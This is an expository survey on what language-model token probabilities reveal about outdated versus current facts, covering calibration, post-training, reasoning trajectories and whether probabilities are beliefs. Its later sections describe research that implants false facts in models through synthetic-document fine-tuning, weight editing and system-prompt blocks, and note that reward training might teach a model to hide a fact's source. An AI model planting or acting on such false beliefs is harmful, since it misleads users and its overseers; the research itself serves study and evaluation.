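Calibration is measured across many answers, so we can't check it for a single fact. Most tests also cover only the most probable answer to each question, so they don't show whether an old value ranked second has a sensible probability.

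In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce its loss. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

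In this argument, an answer is "right" if it matches the text used to score the model. So a model calibrated to pages that mostly give an outdated height will favour that height.

### Rewards and overconfidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 became the standard early example of post-training harming calibration. The base model's token probabilities were well calibrated, but the post-trained model's were less so.

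Nakkiran and colleagues tested the pattern on a much larger scale, with over 650 evaluations of models from several families. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion weights or fewer. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and the version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

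Training on rewards can have this effect because the average reward is highest when the model always gives the answer that raters accept most often. Suppose human raters accept the new value 60% of the time and the old one 40%, and each acceptance gives a reward of 1. A model that gives the new value with probability p receives an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The pretraining loss on text with the same 60/40 split would be lowest at p = 0.6.

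Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The best distribution is then proportional to each answer's starting probability times exp(reward/β), so

margin after = margin before + (reward of new − reward of old) / β

With β = 0.05 and starting probabilities of 60% and 40%, the margin rises from 0.41 to 4.41 nats, and the new value's probability rises to 98.8%. The raters still accept it only 60% of the time. The extra 4 nats come from the reward, so they aren't evidence that the old value is stored less firmly.

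Rewarding only correct answers creates the same pressure in reasoning models. Sarfati and colleagues point out that this reward is the same for a confident mistake and a cautious guess. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes worse calibration as a known result of this training.

A post-trained model may assign 99% probability to a token only because it has learned to commit to one answer, or because it habitually starts replies with that token.

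### Fine-tuning on example answers

Fine-tuning on example answers has less predictable effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) measured them for 12 confidence scores in six models on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of a model's outputs improves when the least confident ones are discarded. A ratio of 1 means the scores rank the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0 means they do no better than discarding at random. The paper calls this calibration, but the ratio tests only the order of the scores, not whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

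Of 216 combinations of score, model and task, 112 got worse after fine-tuning and 104 got better. The change was statistically significant in 43 of those that got worse and 47 of those that got better.

This even split may be partly an artefact of how entropy was scored. Low entropy means high confidence, so average token probability and average token entropy should improve or worsen together. Instead, their changes have opposite signs in all 18 pairs of model and task. For BART, an older model, on reading comprehension, the changes are +0.626 and −0.638. The researchers may have scored entropy without reversing its sign, which would count an improvement in one measure as a decline in the other. Average token probability alone, which is closest to the scores used for old and new values, improved in 13 of the 18 pairs. Four of the five declines were in mathematics.

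The comparison with the original models is also awkward because they often weren't doing the task. Between the first and last passes through the training data, 110 combinations got worse, but only two of those declines were statistically significant.

In the study, average log-probabilities tended to rise with each pass, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 on reading comprehension, the log-probability rose without the answer getting better in 51% of cases. A higher log-probability for a new value after fine-tuning may therefore come partly from the model having learned the style of the training text.

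Base models are safer for measuring how pretraining divided probability between two values. But they often don't answer the question, as the office-holder experiments showed, and they are a poor guide to what users of a chatbot will read. If both the base and post-trained versions of a model are available, scoring them on the same prompts gives an estimate of how much post-training added to the margin between the two values.

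### A memorised answer against one in the prompt

A prompt can also supply an answer that competes with the one the model learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the football world champions as an example. A model trained before the 2026 final would have learned "Argentina", and a prompt can tell it that Spain has since won. Their experiments used false statements instead of outdated ones, as in:

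"The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"

The researchers tested 31 models from four families: Pythia (up to 12 billion weights), GPT-2 (up to 1.5 billion), Qwen3 (up to 32 billion) and Ministral-3 (up to 14 billion). For each prompt, they recorded whether the model favoured the memorised capital or the one in the prompt.

The form of the question had a very large effect on the post-trained Qwen3-14B. The memorised capital won in 0% of cases in the question-and-answer format above, 71% when the prompt was the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when "Of course" preceded that sentence. That is a range of 95 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives the largest swing as 80. GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points.

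Unrelated text could raise or lower the share of answers that models took from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-weight Ministral-3 base model. The earlier bank-balance prompt moved one model's answer toward a number in the context, but other irrelevant text can have the opposite effect. A coherent passage supporting the false statement raised the share in all 31 models.

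The effect of post-training also depended on the model family:

| Change in how often the memorised answer won, compared with the base model | World capitals | Book authors | All six types of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, post-trained | −10.0 points | −11.4 points | −12.7 points |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 points | +38.0 points | +20.9 points |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 points | +4.5 points | −5.0 points |

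Some individual changes were larger than these averages. For book authors, post-training lowered the figure by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-weight Ministral-3 Instruct.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive. This kept the prompts identical, but some of the differences may come from the unfamiliar format. The reasoning models also had only ten tokens in which to answer.

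A model may give few memorised answers because it memorised few, rather than because the prompt overrode them. Without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named 0% of book authors correctly, so they had little memory to override. A test of an old value against a new one in the prompt also needs to be run without the new value, to check whether the model gives the old one.

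### Averaging over wordings

One remedy for this sensitivity is to ask the same question in several ways. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, average the model's answer distributions over m wordings t_i, treating each wording as equally likely:

P(answer) = (1/m) × Σ_i P(answer | t_i)

If we estimate this average by sampling, we have to decide how to divide the samples. Let B be the variance between wordings and S the sampling variance within one wording. With k wordings and n samples of each, the variance of the estimate is

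B/k + S/(k × n)

When the total number of samples, k × n, is fixed, the first term shrinks as k grows and the second stays the same, so it is better to sample many wordings once each than one wording many times. If we can read the probabilities directly, S is zero and only more wordings can help.

Cox and colleagues found the same in practice. They measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one. With six samples per trivia question from GPT-3.5, the figure was 79.0% when all six used the same wording and 84.9% when each used a different one, and accuracy didn't fall. With 12 samples from Llama 2, using six wordings instead of one raised the figure from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat model but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base model. This fits the other evidence that post-training can make a model more sensitive to wording, though both models date from 2023.

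An average can also hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose four wordings of one question give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Wording | Old value | New value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 5% | −2.89 |
| Second | 60% | 30% | −0.69 |
| Third | 10% | 85% | +2.14 |
| Fourth | 2% | 90% | +3.81 |

The probabilities average 40.5% for the old value and 52.5% for the new one, but no single wording comes close to either average. The mean margin is +0.59, with a standard deviation of about 3.0 and a standard error of about 1.5, so four wordings aren't enough to tell which value the model generally favours.

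The average is worth reporting only with the range of margins and the number of wordings in which the old value leads. The average probability of each value estimates how often users who phrase the question in these ways would see it. The mean margin describes the typical preference, but one wording with an extreme margin can dominate it.

The wordings also have to be versions of the same question. Adding a date changes which answers are correct, and adding "of course" implies that the answer is well known, so prompts with either belong in a separate comparison.

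### Reasoning before the answer

Written reasoning also changes what the probabilities reveal, because the model adds to its own prompt. Once it has written "a 2016 survey revised the height to 1,611 metres, so the answer is", the probability that "1,611" comes next is close to 1, even if that answer was much less likely before the reasoning began.

Let c be a piece of reasoning that the model might write after prompt x. The probability of answer a before the model starts to reason is an average over all such pieces:

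P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(a | x, c)

Suppose the model's written reasoning favours the new value 60% of the time and the old value 40% of the time, and the model then gives 99% probability to the value it favoured and 1% to the other. The new value's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 59.8%, but the probabilities for the final token of a single reply will show 99% for one value or the other.

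*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured the rise in confidence by asking seven models the same MMLU exam questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more when that option was wrong. The table shows the calibration error for four of the models, first on all questions and then only on those where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

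| Expected calibration error | All questions, direct | All questions, with reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, the two GPT-4o models were better calibrated with reasoning, probably because it made them more accurate. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, accuracy couldn't change, and calibration error rose in all seven models. None of the seven was specially trained to reason, so the size of the effect may differ in current reasoning models.

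Sampling many complete replies avoids the problem because the model generates new reasoning for each one. The share of replies that end with the old value estimates P(old | x), though estimating the probability of a rare answer still takes many samples.

Even this share may not match how often the model is right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although many individual replies ended with a different answer. The researchers had expected poor calibration here because a model that needs to work out its answer can't predict the distribution of its answers in advance.

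### Interrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also follow the two values while the model reasons. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, add the marker that ends it and the opening words of an answer, and score both values at that point. Repeating this after every sentence produces what *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) calls an answer-distribution trajectory. An invented example for Mount Bartle Frere might look like this:

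| Reasoning so far | 1,622 (old) | 1,611 (new) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 35% | −0.45 |
| Recalls that the mountain is Queensland's highest | 62% | 30% | −0.73 |
| Mentions a survey in 2016 | 8% | 90% | +2.42 |
| States the answer | 0.2% | 99.7% | +6.21 |

The last row mostly shows that the model can copy its own conclusion. The earlier rows show that the old value led until the reasoning mentioned the survey.

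For questions that need only recall, the answer is often settled before the reasoning starts. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests and forced the models to answer. On MMLU-Redux, which relies heavily on recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the forced answers started near chance and improved gradually. Sarfati and colleagues found an intermediate case in a model trained to forecast events. Its forced answer before any reasoning matched its usual answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning mostly strengthened its preference for the leading candidate.

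Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3 models after every sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average over four kinds of task. The answer almost never changed when the model was choosing a software tool, but it changed in about half of cases on multiple-choice questions.

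On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per reply, so Datta and colleagues counted a change as genuine only if it lasted several sentences. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes being able to give the right answer when interrupted from continuing to give it at every later point.

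Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that confidence in an answer rose suddenly during reasoning in three recent models. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about mathematics, the largest one-sentence rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This rise came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, but after only 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. Before that point, gpt-oss-20b sometimes gave a temporary answer an average probability of 0.69, so interrupting the reasoning only once could make a passing guess look like a firm preference.

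Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with reasoning. Their results therefore don't cover facts that a model can recall without reasoning, as it often can with an old or new value.

Reasoning can also move probability toward the wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions that a model for images and text had answered incorrectly. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead, with a score of 0.285. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option had taken the lead, which it kept to the end. The study included only questions the model got wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

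Interrupting the reasoning introduces its own bias, because it forces an answer where the model would normally have continued. Some models carry on reasoning anyway, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes those replies to avoid counting a resumed calculation as an immediate answer. Boppana and colleagues compared only the four option letters, so their forced answers also have the weakness of any renormalised share.

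## Whether these probabilities are beliefs

A credence is how strongly someone believes that a proposition is true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A token probability is how likely a token is to come next in a text, and a false statement can be the most likely continuation. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gave "622" a probability of 23.68% in the sentence about Mount Bartle Frere, but concluding that the model had a credence of 0.24 in the old height requires a further argument.

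The sentence "Mount Bartle Frere is 1,622 metres high" could appear in any of these:

- a newspaper article that quotes a guidebook from 1998
- a novel set in 1985, in which a guide says it to a group of walkers
- an exam question that gives the height from before the 2016 survey and asks students to correct it

Someone who knows the current height and has read as far as "1," should still expect "622" next, and a good language model should assign it a high probability. That prediction would be right even if the model's credence in the old height, supposing it has one, were close to zero. The blogger's plain prompt has none of these cues, but the probability still measures how text with that opening tends to continue.

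Researchers often write about a model's confidence without explaining what they mean. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most of them mean it literally, as a degree of belief. The term can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about film directors and capital cities, not only about which token comes next. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own confidence. Well-calibrated numbers wouldn't be enough for that, because a model could produce them by imitating a careful person.

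Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

### Rules for turning token probabilities into credences

Keeling and Street call a rule that connects the two quantities a bridge principle. To see how such rules differ, suppose we ask a model "Is Mount Bartle Frere 1,622 metres high?" and it gives these invented probabilities for the next token:

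| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 30% |
| Other ways to agree, such as "Correct" | 10% |
| "No" | 18% |
| Other ways to disagree | 2% |
| "Probably" | 25% |
| Anything else, such as "Mount" | 15% |

Under the simple bridge principle, the credence is the probability of "Yes", which is 30%. Keeling and Street reject this principle because "Correct" expresses the same answer. The additive principle therefore sums the probabilities of all the ways to agree, which gives 40%. But the probabilities of the ways to disagree add up to only 20%, so the two totals don't reach 100%. Some of the remaining probability is on tokens that don't answer the question.

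The next step is to divide by the total for agreement and disagreement. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence this way. If as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to a proposition p, and ds(p) that of all replies that dissent from it, then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In the example this is 40/60, or 67%. Because nobody can list every way of agreeing, Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice, which gives 30/48, or 62.5%.

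Different rules have now given credences of 30%, 40%, 62.5% and 67% from the same distribution, some below one half and some above. The last rule is the most defensible, but Keeling and Street object that it discards "Probably" as if it were an irrelevant word. Counting "Probably" as full agreement would raise the credence to 65/85, or 76%, but that isn't right either, because the word expresses less than full confidence. They see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the confidence the word expresses.

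Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out deliberately so that they can test whether a model's hedging matches its credence. The test would be circular if hedging helped to determine the credence. This is a good reason, but if a model almost always hedges, its credence depends on the few replies that don't, which is the usual weakness of a renormalised share.

Keeling and Street's last objection, which applies to every rule of this kind, is that a model's probabilities can depend on how a question is worded. A model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. The choice of any one wording, such as "Is it the case that p?" in Hofweber and colleagues' definition, is therefore arbitrary. Small differences would be tolerable, since people also respond a little differently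 when someone rewords a question. But in experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, the form of the question moved one model's preference for a memorised capital by 95 percentage points. Averaging over wordings would avoid the arbitrary choice, but Keeling and Street point out that we would then need a reason to think that the average is the credence.

Repeated sampling doesn't avoid the problem. If a model names David Fincher as the director in 40 of 100 replies, its credence in that answer isn't necessarily 40%, because the share depends on the temperature and on any cutoff for unlikely tokens. The user chooses these settings, whereas any beliefs the model has would presumably be in its weights. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cutoff is the least arbitrary choice, since it reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. Even then, they know of no mechanism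 that would make the shares match credences.

### What a state needs to count as a belief

All these rules assume that the model has beliefs for the numbers to describe. Something can contain information without having beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in snow contain information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines it. In pretraining, the standard for a model's internal states is instead how well they help predict the training text. If most pages give an outdated figure for something's height, a state that favours that figure meets this standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs,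 even if the models contain an accurate picture of the world.

This could change if post-training rewarded true answers, if the model were connected to a camera, or if it were trained on text chosen for its accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters in post-training can only reward answers they think are true. If the raters haven't heard of the 2016 survey, they will reward the old height.

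The probabilities are hard to interpret on this account. Base models are usually better calibrated than post-trained models, but they have no beliefs. Post-trained models may have beliefs, but training on rewards can push their probabilities towards 0 or 1 without any new evidence about the facts.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that to count as belief-like, a model's internal representation should be accurate, coherent across related claims and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A token probability after one prompt can't establish any of these conditions. Accuracy has to be checked on many facts, coherence on related questions and uniformity on different subjects, while showing use requires evidence about what produces the output.

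A successful truth probe doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs either. Keeling and Street accept that such probes show hidden states contain information about which claims are true. But a probe would also succeed if a model had something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and the information might not come in degrees the way credences do.

### Checking a claim against its negation

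Coherence is the easiest condition to test with token probabilities alone. A credence in a claim and a credence in its negation should add up to one:

cr(p) + cr(not p) = 1

Suppose we ask a model whether it is the case that Mount Bartle Frere is more than 1,620 metres high. It gives "yes" a probability of 56% and "no" 24%, so its credence in the claim is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. When we ask whether it is the case that the mountain is *not* more than 1,620 metres high, it gives "yes" and "no" 40% each, so its credence in the negation is 0.50. The two credences add up to 1.20.

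The usual argument against such credences concerns accuracy. We can penalise each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and add up the penalties. The result is the Brier score, and lower is better. Subtracting 0.10 from each credence in the example makes them coherent:

| Credence in the claim and its negation | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if the claim is false |
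|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair has the lower penalty however high the mountain is. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. Hofweber and colleagues use his result to argue that models trained to be truthful ought to have coherent credences. They don't make coherence part of their definition, so a model that fails the check still has credences, but they are irrational.

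A failure can have more mundane causes. The model may favour "yes", as Qwen3-0.6B did in the tests by Villuri and colleagues. "No" is also an ambiguous reply to a negative question, because "No, it isn't" agrees with the negation. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking about the opposite claim in positive words ("Is it 1,620 metres or less?") and by offering labelled answers in both orders.

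Passing the check proves little by itself. A model with a credence of 0.5 in everything would pass. So would a model with a credence of 0.95 in the outdated height and 0.05 in its negation.

Testing for coherence also requires separate prompts, because the probabilities of "611" and "622" after the same text can never total more than 1, whether or not the model is coherent. If we ask about each height in its own question, the model might have a credence of 0.85 in 1,611 and 0.60 in 1,622. These credences are incoherent because the mountain can't have both heights, yet they total more than 1.

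A base model's incoherence may only mean that it learned its training text well. Hofweber and colleagues note that people learn from a world without contradictions, whereas models learn from text full of them. If enough pages assert a claim and enough others deny it, a base model could have a credence above one half in both the claim and its negation. A post-trained model is trained both to match its text and to be truthful, and these demands conflict, so we can't tell whether its contradictions come from the text or from a failure to be rational.

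To separate these causes, researchers need to know how contradictory the training text is. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from scratch on a partly synthetic dataset whose coherence they could control (*Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*). According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the data, which they take as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models. But a model that only matches the frequencies in its text would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't distinguish rationality from good text prediction.

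Hase and colleagues also compared an edited model's probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian, who revises the odds between two answers by multiplying them by how much more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other. For example, a Bayesian might have a credence of 0.9 in the old height and 0.1 in the new one, then read a report that would be 18 times as likely if the new height were right. The odds for the new height would rise from 1:9 to 18:9, and the credence in it from 0.1 to 0.67. Every related credence would have to change too, including the credence that the mountain is more than 1,620 metres high.

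The editing methods fell far short of this standard. In this example, an edit that raises the probability of the new height to 99% goes too far, and one that leaves the probability of the related claim unchanged creates a contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues don't call the model irrational for this, because the researcher changes the weights from outside and the model doesn't weigh any evidence. The comparison therefore tests the editing method, but we can still ask whether the model's credences are coherent after the edit.

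### Predicting an answer and estimating a chance

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, reject the use of token probabilities as probabilities of events in the world. They distinguish three tasks that can require three different distributions over the same words. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands on heads 60% of the time:

- To continue ordinary text about a coin toss, a model should match how often writers mention heads, which may be more than 60%.
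- To predict the next toss as accurately as possible, it should say "heads" every time. This is right 60% of the time, whereas saying "heads" in 60% of replies would be right in only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.
- To report the chance of heads, it should write "60%".

Only the third task requires the probability of the event. The first depends on what people choose to write about. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The second task, like training on rewards, favours putting all the probability on the best guess. Wagner and Abend therefore regard much of what other researchers call overconfidence in post-trained models as a category error, because the probability of writing an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that it is right.

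An answer's token probability would match the actual chance that the answer is right only if the model estimated that chance accurately and chose its answers at random in proportion to the estimate. Training for accuracy discourages choosing at random. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its reply instead, which they call second-order prediction. Training for accuracy then doesn't push the model to exaggerate, because the accurate reply is the estimate itself.

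They make a similar point about disagreement among people. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that samples its answers in the same proportions will assert this with full confidence in one conversation out of ten. A reply that describes the disagreement and the evidence would be more useful. Likewise, a chatbot that gives the old height in 1% of conversations is less helpful than one that always gives the current height and mentions the revision.

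Wagner and Abend cite studies in which the probabilities that models stated were often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than those computed from tokens. Sampling can change the stated number from one reply to the next, which is why Keeling and Street think a single stated confidence can't directly reveal a credence. A model can also learn to state numbers that merely sound reasonable. But stated probabilities are at least estimates of how likely an answer is to be true, so better training could improve them.

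Their argument rules out interpreting 23.68% as a credence, but it is a weaker objection to comparing two answers. The margin between the answers shows which one a model is more likely to write after a given prompt, and how training changes that. Token probabilities are the right measure here because these are claims about text.

The margin may even tell us something about credences if we make further assumptions. Suppose a model has credences c_new and c_old, and its training text makes it favour each answer by a fixed factor b. Then

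margin = ln(c_new / c_old) + ln(b_new / b_old)

With credences of 0.6 in the new value and 0.4 in the old, and a text bias of 3 to 1 towards the old, the margin is 0.41 − 1.10, or −0.69. The negative sign is misleading, because the credence in the new value is higher. If training raises that credence to 0.9, the margin becomes 2.20 − 1.10, or +1.10. The margin and the log-odds of the credences have both risen by 1.79, so the bias cancels out when we compare checkpoints.

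Training for accuracy distorts the margin differently. If it multiplies the log-odds by 5, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a margin of 2.03, and the new value gets 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The margin now has the right sign but is five times too large. A real model may have both distortions, and post-training can change them. This makes a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version harder to interpret than one between checkpoints from the same stage of training.

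### When stated and written probabilities disagree

If token probabilities were degrees of belief, a model that states the right odds should also write outcomes that match those odds. Mondal and colleagues tested this by comparing models' multiple-choice answers (explicit reasoning) with their sentence completions (implicit reasoning) in about 1,300 scenarios involving dice, coins, arbitrary choices and medical statistics.

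One scenario involved a choice between options described in the prompt as equally likely. The models correctly answered a multiple-choice question that the options were equally likely, but favoured option "A" when completing the sentence. The table gives the lowest and highest probability of "A" among the ten models.

| Number of equally likely options | Correct probability of "A" | Lowest | Highest |
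|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 72% (Llama-3.3-70B) | 99% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| 4 | 25% | 36% (Llama-3.3-70B) | 91% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| 6 | 17% | 24% (Llama-3.3-70B) | 79% (Gemma 3 27B) |

The labels also mattered. Mistral-Small-24B favoured the option mentioned first when the labels were "Heads" and "Tails", but with "Left" and "Right" as equally likely outcomes, it didn't favour "Right" even when the prompt mentioned it first.

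Given Wagner and Abend's distinction, the 99% in the table isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model that has to guess between equally likely options loses no accuracy by always choosing "A". But a model does lose accuracy by favouring an outcome that is less likely than another, and the models did this in the medical scenarios, as in the earlier example of anxiety and burnout, and with dice. When a clue such as "an even number below 3" left only one possible result, every model favoured it. The models often favoured an unlikely result if several were possible, even though they could usually pick the right probability from a list.

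Mondal and colleagues suggest that the implicit probability could be interpreted as the model's credence. But if a model states one probability and generates outcomes with another, at least one of them isn't its credence, and we can't tell which from the experiment. A model's statements can also conflict with what it writes when facts are outdated. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, called the figure of 1,622 metres outdated but still put it in a table.

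### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Another approach is to ask what else a model should do if it believes something. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, and tested whether they behaved like facts learned in pretraining. The false facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One gave the standard temperature for baking cakes as 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

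The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- **Prompting:** they put the most convincing of 20 texts written by another model into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation.
- **Editing:** they used AlphaEdit to change the weights, after breaking each fact into single-sentence claims.
- **Synthetic-document fine-tuning:** they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

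They then tested three properties. To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but the prompt didn't mention it. A model that believes the higher baking temperature is correct should use it in code for a smart oven and allow for it when writing a bakery's safety rules or estimating its maintenance budget.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted false fact, and had a second model argue against that fact over four turns. To test internal representation, they used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false.

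A high token probability for the false answer after a direct question would guarantee success on only one of these tests:

| Test | Does a high token probability guarantee a pass? |
|---|---|
| Direct question, no challenge | Yes, if the reply begins with that answer |
| Claim and negation | No, the negation is a separate prompt |
| Tasks, consequences and estimates | No, the answer may not appear in them at all |
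| Warning, error-finding and debate | No, each adds text that can change the answer |
| Truth probe | No, it reads hidden states instead of the output |

Prompting made the model use the false fact in code and estimates almost as if it had learned it, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on most tests, although it had passed the usual editing test on 99% of 1,000 facts in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Those facts were simpler and the model was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the usual test is easy to pass.

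Facts implanted with synthetic documents mostly persisted when challenged. Telling the model that they were false lowered its acceptance of them only slightly, and in debates it often argued that they were true. In a separate test of six facts in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. One reply mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still gave the implanted value, 450 °F, so the old value was still available to the model.

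The most obvious falsehoods were less stable. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single token probability from the physics problem would not have revealed this inconsistency.

Slocum and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies and left ambiguous ones out of the score, so a model that clearly endorsed the false fact in half of its replies and hedged in the other half would score 100%. When asked directly about events after the model's training data ended, the fine-tuned model declined to answer about 20% of questions and the original model about 50%.

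The results also depended on the choice of probe. The standard probe classified most facts implanted by prompting or synthetic documents as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

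The probe can tell the false facts apart, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. The researchers also implanted true facts to control for this, but they still don't treat the probe's success as proof.

### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic-document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a labelled block of its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact in such a block. They then filled the block with facts absent from the training data and asked the model about them.

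A reply counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the block or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Requiring that the model not cite the prompt makes a large difference. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90% of new ones, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Most of its agreement was compliance with the prompt, which its probability of giving the false answer would not have distinguished from belief.

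To test robustness, Sutradhar and Roger asked about each of 25 false facts eight times. Each time, they asked the model whether the claim was accurate, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and then said that they had checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. An attempt counted only if the model endorsed the false fact at the start and after both objections. For comparison, they trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one of the facts.

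The model with the fact in its prompt had been trained to accept such facts, so its result doesn't show the effect of an ordinary prompt. It kept to the fact more reliably than the original model did with the same prompt, but still less reliably than the models trained on that fact.

In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using a fact without citing the prompt. Its score under push-back rose but stayed below that of the separately trained models. They warn that the reward could have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without making it believe the fact any more. To check this, they used a refined version of the logit lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but rare in the trained model when the fact was in the block.

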